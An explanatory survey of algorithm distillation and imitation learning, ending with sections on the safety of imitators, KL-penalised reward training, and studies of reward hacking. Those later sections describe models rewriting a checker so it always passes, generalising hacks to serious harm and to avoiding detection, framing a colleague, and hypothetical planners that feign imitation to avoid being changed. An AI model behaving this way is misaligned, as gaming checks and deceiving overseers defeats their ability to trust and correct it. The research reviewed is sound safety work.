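Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse both methods. For algorithm distillation, let T be the number of steps in a learning history and n the number of histories, each from a task drawn at random from the same distribution. If every reward is between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

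|student's total reward − source's total reward| ≤ c T² × (√(ln(N T/δ)/n) + √ε)

Both totals are averages over that distribution of tasks. N measures the size of the class of networks the student comes from, c is a constant, and ε measures how far the best network in the class is from reproducing the source. Under realisability, ε is zero and the gap vanishes as n grows.

The guarantee therefore covers new tasks only if they come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and only for the first T steps. Because it bounds the gap between student and source in both directions, a student for which the bound is small can't do much better than its source on average. If the source learns poorly, training on more histories will only make the student copy that poor learning more accurately.

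The bound is also loose. If we ignore the logarithm, doubling the length of the histories requires 16 times as many of them to keep the same limit on the gap. Lin and colleagues work out an example with LinUCB as the source, a relative of UCB that estimates payouts from the features of each option. For histories of 100 steps, keeping only the factors that depend on T, the student would need about 10¹³ histories before the imitation error fell to the level of LinUCB's own losses, while the experiments used a few thousand. Under realisability, Foster and colleagues' argument about whole histories should remove one factor of T from the bound, since a learning history is one long episode, but the requirement would still be far above what researchers collect.

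For a student trained on optimal actions, the bound is relative to Thompson sampling and has an extra factor of √R, where R measures how much the training histories differ from those Thompson sampling would produce. The algorithm that collected the histories needn't perform well, but a large mismatch can greatly increase the number of histories needed. Suppose there are two actions, the histories come from choosing between them by coin toss, and Thompson sampling strongly favours one action at nearly every step. Over T steps, R is then close to 2ᵀ. For 20 steps that is about a million, so the student needs about a million times as many histories for the same guarantee. In algorithm distillation R is 1, because the student imitates the algorithm that produced the histories.

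One assumption in the analysis of algorithm distillation doesn't fit the navigation experiments. It supposes that the source's next action depends only on the recorded history, while a source that pools the experience of 100 copies uses a great deal that any one copy's record leaves out. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive a formula that allows for this. With unlimited data, the student follows

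π(a | x) = ∑ P(M | x) × P(a | x, M), summed over the possible tasks M

where x is the history so far and P(a | x, M) is how often the source takes action a after that history on task M. If the source uses nothing but the history, the last factor is the same for every task and the student simply reproduces the source. If the source had other information, the student guesses which task it faces and then acts as the source typically did at that stage of that task. It may then behave as if it had learned something that it has only recognised. Its guess also counts its own past actions as evidence about the task, so the self-delusion of the door game could return.

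### Longer memories and harder tasks

Laskin and colleagues used tasks with short episodes, partly because a transformer's computation grows with the square of the context's length. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. The paper tested this on four simulated robots: an arm that had to reach a hidden point, another that had to push an object to a hidden place, a two-legged runner that had to match an unstated speed, and a four-legged one that had to run in an unstated direction.

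The training sets were small, with 70, 35, 15 and 30 tasks respectively. Beaussant and Mounsif trained each student three times and tested it on ten unseen tasks each time. Mamba earned more reward than a transformer of similar size on all four robots, but only slightly more on the reaching and speed-matching tasks.

Longer contexts helped on some tasks. On the speed-matching task, the only student that learned effectively had a context covering a whole learning history, thinned to one episode in eight. Students with shorter contexts soon stopped improving. On the pushing task, students with short contexts did well almost immediately, so they had little left to learn during the test. The pushing result is therefore weak evidence of copied learning.

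The student did not outperform the source algorithm. Beaussant and Mounsif use that algorithm's final reward as the ideal level, and the student came close to it on the reaching task but fell clearly short on the other three. The test tasks were new targets, speeds and directions for the same robots, so they required variations on skills that the training histories already contained.

Ma and colleagues kept the transformer but added a compressed memory. Their student model, RAD, takes its most recent steps as input in full. When the space for these steps fills up, a second network condenses the older steps and the previous memory into a small, fixed number of vectors. A learned gate controls how much of the old memory is overwritten.

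They tested whether this memory survives an interruption. The source algorithm was UCB, and each history had 50 plays of a set of slot machines, then a stretch of random actions with no reward, then 50 more plays of the same machines. The students trained on 1,000 tasks with a 50-step interruption and were tested on 100 new tasks. An ordinary distilled student with a short context forgot what it had learned and had to explore again. A student with a context long enough for the whole history did much better. Its regret, meaning the reward it lost compared with always playing the best machine, was 6.9 over 100 plays, while an untrained student's was about 33.

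RAD did at least as well, and its advantage grew when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, longer than any in training, because it still matched UCB while the long-context student became much worse. RAD also needed only 16% of the long-context student's computation per action. However, a copy of UCB can be expected at best to match UCB, so this experiment tests memory and can't show whether a student could outdo its teacher.

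RAD also outperformed ordinary algorithm distillation at finding a hidden goal in a nine-by-nine room. Ma and colleagues held out about a tenth of the 81 possible goals for testing. Each training history lasted 1,000 steps, or 50 episodes, and they ran the students for longer than that. Students with different kinds of compressed memory all improved with experience, and RAD's standard version had a clearer lead after the fiftieth episode. The student therefore kept functioning beyond the length of its training histories, but the experiment compared kinds of memory and doesn't establish that the student surpassed the source's final level.

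The key-and-door task provides limited evidence about what happens when the source algorithm is weak. The source remained far from optimal, and both RAD and ordinary algorithm distillation earned less reward than a student trained on optimal actions. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the source. A student with a general ability to improve might have exceeded the performance in its records, but these students did not improve enough to match the one trained on optimal actions. However, even with longer training, the source might have stopped improving before it became optimal, in which case a perfect copy of its learning would have stopped too.

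On a set of robot-arm tasks, with 50 versions for training and 50 for testing, RAD generally matched or beat ordinary algorithm distillation while using about 7% of the computation. The test versions again had objects and goals in new positions, but the type of task was familiar.

### Can frozen weights contain a learning process?

Critics of algorithm distillation doubt that a student could copy long-term learning even with perfect records. Their argument starts from an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which considers every possible program and favours the simplest that fit the data. Suppose this predictor is given a record of a deep Q-network learning an Atari game from scratch over a million steps. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the value of each action and adjusts its weights as rewards arrive. The predictor would eventually find the program the Q-network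 runs, including the rule for changing its weights. It could then run that program for ten million more steps and predict strategies the Q-network had not yet learned.

Training a transformer selects the best predictor from a far smaller set of possibilities, the functions that a transformer of that size can compute. When training ends, the transformer's weights are frozen, so it has to represent everything the Q-network learns from then on in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing its context. Each of the Q-network's millions of updates starts from the result of the last. In a transformer, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so a network with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 dependent steps before it outputs an action, however long its context is.

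On this view, the only practical way to find out what a million updates produce is to carry them out. A system that does this is running the original learning algorithm, so imitation has added nothing. The critics accept that a model's activations can imitate a few updates, and that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of study. They deny that it can imitate the process of studying well enough to continue it through years of work on a subject missing from its training data.

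The argument is strongest for learners whose updates can't be abbreviated, but some learning algorithms allow shortcuts. UCB's next choice depends only on each machine's average payout and number of tries, and a network can add up payouts in any order. Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for UCB-VI, which learns to act in worlds with a limited number of states. A transformer with 2H + 8 layers, where H is the length of an episode, can exactly reproduce a slightly randomised version of it. For 20-step episodes that means 48 layers, whether the history contains 50 episodes or 5,000, although longer histories require wider layers. Their construction for LinUCB solves an equation by repeated approximation, and needs a number of layers that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. There is no obvious shortcut of either kind for computing a deep Q-network's weights.

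One reply to the critics is that language models can write notes. Each new word passes through all the layers and then becomes part of the input, so a model that writes 1,000 words goes through the whole stack at least 1,000 times. This removes the fixed limit on dependent steps. The critics answer that the notes are only more text for a model whose weights have not changed. They imagine training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it several linear algebra textbooks as context. Nobody has run this experiment, but the critics predict that the model would understand its own notes on eigenvectors no better than the textbooks. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the model would have to work up from the basics again at every word.

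Defenders of the idea point to the activations that a transformer stores for earlier words and uses when processing later ones. If a model wrote a clear explanation of matrices, the stored activations for that explanation could serve the same purpose as updated weights, and the model could build on them. But a layer processing a new word can use only what lower layers calculated for the earlier words. Conclusions reached in the top layers can return to the bottom layers only as written words, which carry much less information. The defenders concede this but reply that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its own lower layers absorb quickly. They agree that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient.

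This exchange applies more to language models than to the students in the experiments above, which could output only game moves or robot movements, not notes.

Another reply is that the obstacle is the transformer, not imitation. A network that carries a state from step to step can make an update at each step that builds on the last, for as long as it runs. In principle, a large enough state could hold the weights of another learner. If the learner applies the same rule at every step, the student might also pick up that rule from short records and keep applying it. In one small informal experiment, a recurrent network trained to imitate UCB over 50 plays kept learning successfully up to play 100. This agrees with RAD's results on long interruptions.

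Both results involve a source whose knowledge fits into a few numbers per machine, so they don't show that a student could store the millions of weights of a deep network. The critics accept that a recurrent network could do this in principle, but they expect that no practical amount of training would produce one that does, and that such a network would run far more slowly than the original algorithm.

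### Telling copied skills from copied learning

The most direct way to test whether a student has copied the learning process is to end the records before the source has finished learning. Suppose a source's score rises from 0 to 100 over 1,000 episodes and reaches 40 after 300. The developer trains a student on only the first 300 episodes of each history, then runs it for 1,000 episodes on a new task. A student that has only stored a series of increasingly skilled behaviours should improve quickly to about 40 and stop, whereas one that has copied the learning process should keep improving and discover strategies that are not in its training data.

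A fast rise to 40 would not be evidence of copied learning, just as the apprentice's use of the short cut on the first day is not. A score slightly above 40 would be ambiguous, because a student can score a little higher than the histories it imitates by making fewer random mistakes or by combining the best parts of several of them. Reaching 100 on the tasks should therefore require something qualitatively different, such as using a tool that the source first uses in its five-hundredth episode.

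The result would also depend on what the source can do from the same point. If the source stops at 40 when left to continue, a student that stops there has copied it correctly. The source should learn from a single stream of experience, and the record should include all of it, so that the student has the same evidence. The student's memory must be long enough to hold what it discovers after episode 300, or the test won't distinguish forgetting from an inability to learn.

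A useful comparison would be a second student trained on the same episodes in random order. It would see every skill in the records but not the order in which the source acquired them. If it improved as much on new tasks as the first student did, then seeing the episodes in their original order would not have helped the first student.

Changing a task partway through would test whether a model can adapt when its environment changes. Run and Ding argue that success on unseen tasks and a high average reward don't show this ability, because old experience may mislead the model after a change. Suppose a student has found the quick route in a new town, and the bridge on it then closes for repairs. A student that has learned only to search until something works and then repeat it may keep driving to the bridge. A good source algorithm would start trying other routes after the rewards fell, and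 a student that had copied its learning should do so after about the same number of wasted trips.

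## Does an imitator of a reward-seeking agent become one?

Suppose a delivery company pays couriers a bonus for every scan of a delivered parcel, and one courier has noticed that scanning each parcel twice earns two bonuses. A learner trained to imitate the behaviour in this courier's records will also scan twice. As long as the payment system stays the same, the learner earns what the courier earned, and its behaviour doesn't show whether its goal is to earn bonuses.

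Suppose the company's new software ignores second scans but pays for scans of empty boxes. A learner that picked up only the habit will keep scanning parcels twice, while one that pursues bonuses and understands the new software will start scanning empty boxes, although no courier in the records did. A learner might also scan empty boxes because it predicts that the courier it is imitating would. We could identify such a mimic by asking it to imitate an honest courier, since it would then stop cheating.

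### Planners inside imitators

David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that imitating people might produce an AI with dangerous goals. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn a good approximation of that planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the learner may contain a planner whose aims differ from the person's. Such a planner is likely to seek things that help with almost any aim, such as money or control.

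In Krueger's example, the person plans only a limited time ahead, and the AI infers a planner without that limit. Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the AI to models that don't plan.

One reply is that the data would quickly rule out a dangerously powerful planner. Such a planner would take over the world, or do something similarly drastic, in pursuit of almost any goal, and the people in the records don't. Suppose a predictor starts by giving the powerful planner a million times more weight than a human-like one, because the powerful planner is simpler to describe. If each recorded decision is twice as likely under the human-like planner, 20 decisions cancel that advantage, and 40 make the human-like planner about a million times more probable. A planner with human abilities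 and a slightly wrong goal could still fit the records, but it would be no more powerful than a person.

Krueger thought this was a very good argument, but replied that he had in mind a neural network, not an ideal predictor. A network often seems to learn a general idea first and the exceptions later, so it might learn to plan before it learned the limits of human planning, and it could be dangerous in between. This danger seems small when a network learns from a fixed record, because the network doesn't act until its developers deploy it. It would matter more if they stopped training too early or used on-policy training, in which the learner acts while it is learning.

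The records also fit a planner that differs from the person only in situations the records don't cover. Suppose one planner discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 a day and another by 0.999. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 in ten days, both wait, since they value the later reward at 1.81 and 1.98. With a delay of 100 days the values are 0.73 and 1.81, so the first planner takes 1 now and the second still waits. A record without long delays fits both planners. If the person's discount factor were 0.99 and the learner acquired 0.999, the learner would have a longer horizon than the person.

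### Cohen and Hutter's case for safety

Cohen and Hutter note in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that gained such control and accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, they think anyone who predicts this outcome must justify every step with great care.

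The guarantees for cloning give this argument some support. If the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's histories and people's is one in a million, at most one in a million of the imitator's histories contains something no person would do. That still allows 1,000 exceptions in a billion histories, though most would presumably be ordinary blunders. The guarantee applies only in situations like those in the records. Thousands of fast copies of one person working together would be a new situation, so the records don't show what the person would do in it.

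Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments that imitation is dangerous, including their own version of Krueger's. According to this version, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner will sometimes model human actions as optimal. When it later acts in a similar situation, it will pursue X optimally, which typically involves taking control of everything that could interfere.

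They dispute the claim that human actions look optimal. If the optimal way to finish a paper or build a computer chip is to take over the world first as a precaution, then even the most painstaking human work is easy to distinguish from optimal behaviour. They say the argument seems plausible only if "competence" changes meaning, from ordinary good work when the learner watches people to world domination when the learner acts.

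They also dispute the next step, because the learner has to explain the whole dataset, even if people happened to act optimally in a few situations. A rule that people act like perfect optimisers in situations A, B and C, and like people otherwise, is more complicated than the rule that they always act like people. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so an explanation isn't rewarded for being similar to a better one. If a small change would improve the predictions, an advanced learner will probably make it.

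Both objections depend on the demonstrators being human. If the records come instead from an artificial agent that reinforcement learning has made nearly optimal at its task, "accomplish X optimally" may both fit every recorded action and be the simplest explanation. If the agent stayed within human limits only because the task gave it no chance to exceed them, the records don't show what it would do with more options. This case matters in practice because developers often train language models on the outputs of other models.

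The other argument, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that if an imitator can simulate people reasoning from ends to means, some part of it can reason that way. That part might discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and then control them.

Cohen and Hutter answer that predicting people requires only human reasoning, which is good but somewhat lazy. They also argue that working out a plan differs from carrying it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose it works out which emails a person would send to get computers built. No computers get built unless something sends the emails. The subroutine could act on the world directly only if its list of actions described the memory of the machine it runs on, and imitating a human planner doesn't require such a list.

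This is a good answer to the worry that a subroutine will pursue its own goals. It offers less protection when developers connect the imitator to a real email account, because the imitator then sends the emails it predicts, so safety depends on whose plan it is predicting. An accurate imitator of the courier who scans twice would carry out the courier's plan for more bonuses, even if it had no hidden goal of its own.

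A more elaborate worry is that a planner inside the network will imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training such a planner does nothing useful except approve the output of the part of the network that predicts people. A part that always approved would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They are less confident of this than of their other views because it depends on how the network is built.

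### Adding a reward to a good imitator

Developers often start with an imitator and train it to earn more reward, with a penalty or limit on its KL divergence from the original. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that training with such a penalty ideally produces the original policy reweighted by reward, a formula that DPO also uses. An output that starts with zero probability therefore stays impossible, but one that starts with a small probability can become common if its reward is high.

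This makes the imitator's small errors important. Suppose a courier never opens parcels, but an imitator gives opening them a probability of 0.1%. An agent that also opens parcels 0.1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator. The divergence from courier to imitator, which training makes small, is about 0.001. But the divergence from agent to courier is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the courier never does.

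Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a KL limit may hardly restrain an agent in new situations, even when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that favours accounts of human behaviour with short programs. Let U be the agent's measure of success and E an event that has just happened for the first time. For any target v below the best value that the agent could achieve according to the predictor, there is a policy that exceeds v and satisfies

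KL(agent ‖ imitator) ≤ constant × (K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d)

Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, ξ is the probability the predictor gave the history so far, and d is a small fixed number. The limit covers the agent's whole remaining life.

The proof pairs each account of human behaviour with a rival account, in which people act exactly the same way until E happens and then pursue U. If the rival's program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Data from before E doesn't change this ratio, because the two accounts make the same predictions until then. After E, the imitator gives a probability of about one in a million to pursuing U. The KL divergence from the imitator of an agent that does so is therefore about 14, however long the agent continues.

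More data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They mention self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem also qualifies the reply to Krueger. The records can rule out that people are always ruthless optimisers, but not that they will become ruthless after some unprecedented event. The imitator alone would very rarely act on that second idea. A reward-maximising agent looks for whatever behaviour gets the most reward within its limit, so it can make the rare behaviour routine. Cohen and Hutter are authors of both papers, and the defence of imitation alone in one is therefore compatible with the warning in the other against adding a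 reward to it.

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another model. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the imitator to 10 or 20 over an episode of 256 tokens. With a limit of 10, an agent can always do something that the imitator would do in only about one episode in 22,000.

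The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and a long series of these added up to a high total. Most of the divergence came early in the conversation, when the agent switched to silence. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so continuing it added little divergence. With a limit of 20, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's better than those of the trained agents in 85% of cases with a limit of 10 and 89% with a limit of 20.

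Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from that of real people than from that of the model of them. The experiment supports the claim that a reward can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't show that reward-maximising policies are generally simple, which the theory also requires, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

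Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps every account of the demonstrator that is plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these accounts assigns. Suppose one account gives the bridge a probability of 70% and the ferry 30%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The cautious imitator chooses the bridge 60% of the time and the ferry 30%, and asks for help the remaining 10%. If the true account is among those it keeps, any agent within a given KL limit of the cautious imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate this method. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, change the agent's beliefs about reward instead. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a very large loss possible, so it avoids untried schemes once it is earning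 well.

### Can imitation be both safe and capable?

Supporters of imitation as a route to safe AI argue that a faithful model of a person already contains that person's values and, when run, pursues them as the person would. Running the model on faster computers could then produce a superhuman researcher. Supporters accept that the model would have to stay faithful in new circumstances and over long periods, which is a hard problem.

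Critics object that a cloned model with frozen weights can't match people, who keep learning for years. If developers add a separate system for continual learning, imitation alone no longer determines what the agent does, so an argument that pure imitation is safe no longer applies to it. If a Pac-Man agent learns from players who are kind to the ghosts, and reinforcement learning then improves its score, the kindness will soon disappear. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) similarly reports that training gpt-oss-20b, a language model, to have a good character did not prevent it from cheating after reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating.

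The supporters answer that they want better methods for imitating people over longer periods, including how people learn, rather than a second objective. The critics doubt that any form of pure imitation could do this, for the same reasons they doubt that algorithm distillation can copy long-term learning. The supporters think future methods could even continue the improvement of AlphaZero, a chess program that learns by playing itself, if the imitator had the same simulator and played about as many games.

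Even if the supporters are right, the safety argument weakens as the imitator improves. At the start, developers can compare the imitator's behaviour with what the person did. After years of simulated study, they have no such record and must trust that the imitator changes its mind as the person would have.

### What language models learn from examples of cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the score's designer didn't intend. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* lists several ways a language model might come to do this on a given task. It might have imitated text that shows the hack, stumbled on the hack during reinforcement learning, or learned to hack other tasks and generalised. An imitator that generalised from the hacks it copied to new tasks would have learned more than those specific hacks.

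*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested this with 8,993 artificial tasks. Each prompt explained how the reward would be calculated and made clear that the hack was forbidden. In one task, a drone earned points for every fire it detected and could earn more by starting one. Training GPT-4.1 on examples of hacks that did only minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where the hack required serious harm. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to avoid detection.

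These increases could mean that the model had learned to pursue reward, or only to break rules. To distinguish between the two, the dataset includes control tasks that don't reward bad behaviour. A model that pursued reward would behave honestly on these tasks, but one that had learned to break rules would still misbehave. Human checkers found that only 64% of the control tasks reliably worked as intended, compared with 88% of the hackable tasks, which the main results come from. All the tasks also had a similar structure. Since GPT-4.1 already hacked 28% of the serious-harm tasks, the examples may have strengthened an existing tendency instead of creating a new one.

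Hacks that a model learns by imitation can have little effect until a later stage of training rewards them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a program that checked the answer, and let the models edit both. The researchers collected demonstrations from a stronger model, o4-mini, and kept only the roughly 15,600 that passed the check. In fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%), o4-mini had cheated, for example by rewriting the check so that it always passed.

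After imitating the demonstrations, the smaller models still almost never cheated. When reinforcement learning then rewarded them for passing the check, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Neither learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without the demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated in either case. In another test with 2,000 demonstrations, raising the share that showed cheating from 5% to 10% or 20% made three smaller models start cheating sooner. This fits the theory about KL limits, since the reward made a behaviour common that had only a small probability after imitation.

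When Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it nearly always disabled the check, as some of the demonstrations did. A smaller model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone always changed the puzzle's target number instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that demonstrations teach a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat, although the two models also differed in size. The cheating also spread to other programming tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers some evidence that models learn more than specific tricks. It tested models on types of exploit missing from their training examples. For at least one type, two models found the exploit only after fine-tuning.

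What an imitator learns from a hack also depends on whether the training data include a reason for it. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes experiments in which developers added an instruction to the training prompts to write code that passes the given test but fails on most other inputs. The model still imitated this kind of code in training, but hacked much less afterwards. It can learn the hack as a case of following instructions. Similarly, a learner would draw a different lesson from the courier's double scans if the records included an order to test the scanner. The tasks were simple, and the method may not work as well on more complex ones.

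If learning to hack made a model pursue reward in general, we might expect its behaviour to change more widely. In an informal experiment, GPT-4.1 gave few bad answers to the usual test questions after training on realistic but harmless coding hacks. In one bad answer, it reasoned that the user wanted a provocative reply. It misbehaved in other tests, sometimes strategically, but stopped by the third turn of a conversation. This looks more like a role that the examples suggested than a lasting goal.

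Results are also mixed for models that discover hacks through reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that its models sometimes found new hacks in new environments and sought reward where it was fairly easy to get, but that their behaviour otherwise changed very little. By contrast, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that Llama-3.3-70B became more willing to do things like framing a colleague after learning to hack coding tests. Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable prevented this.

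Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same attitude by imitation, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its average misconduct score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without seeing the documents. A model's statements about its aims therefore poorly predict what it will do after further training.
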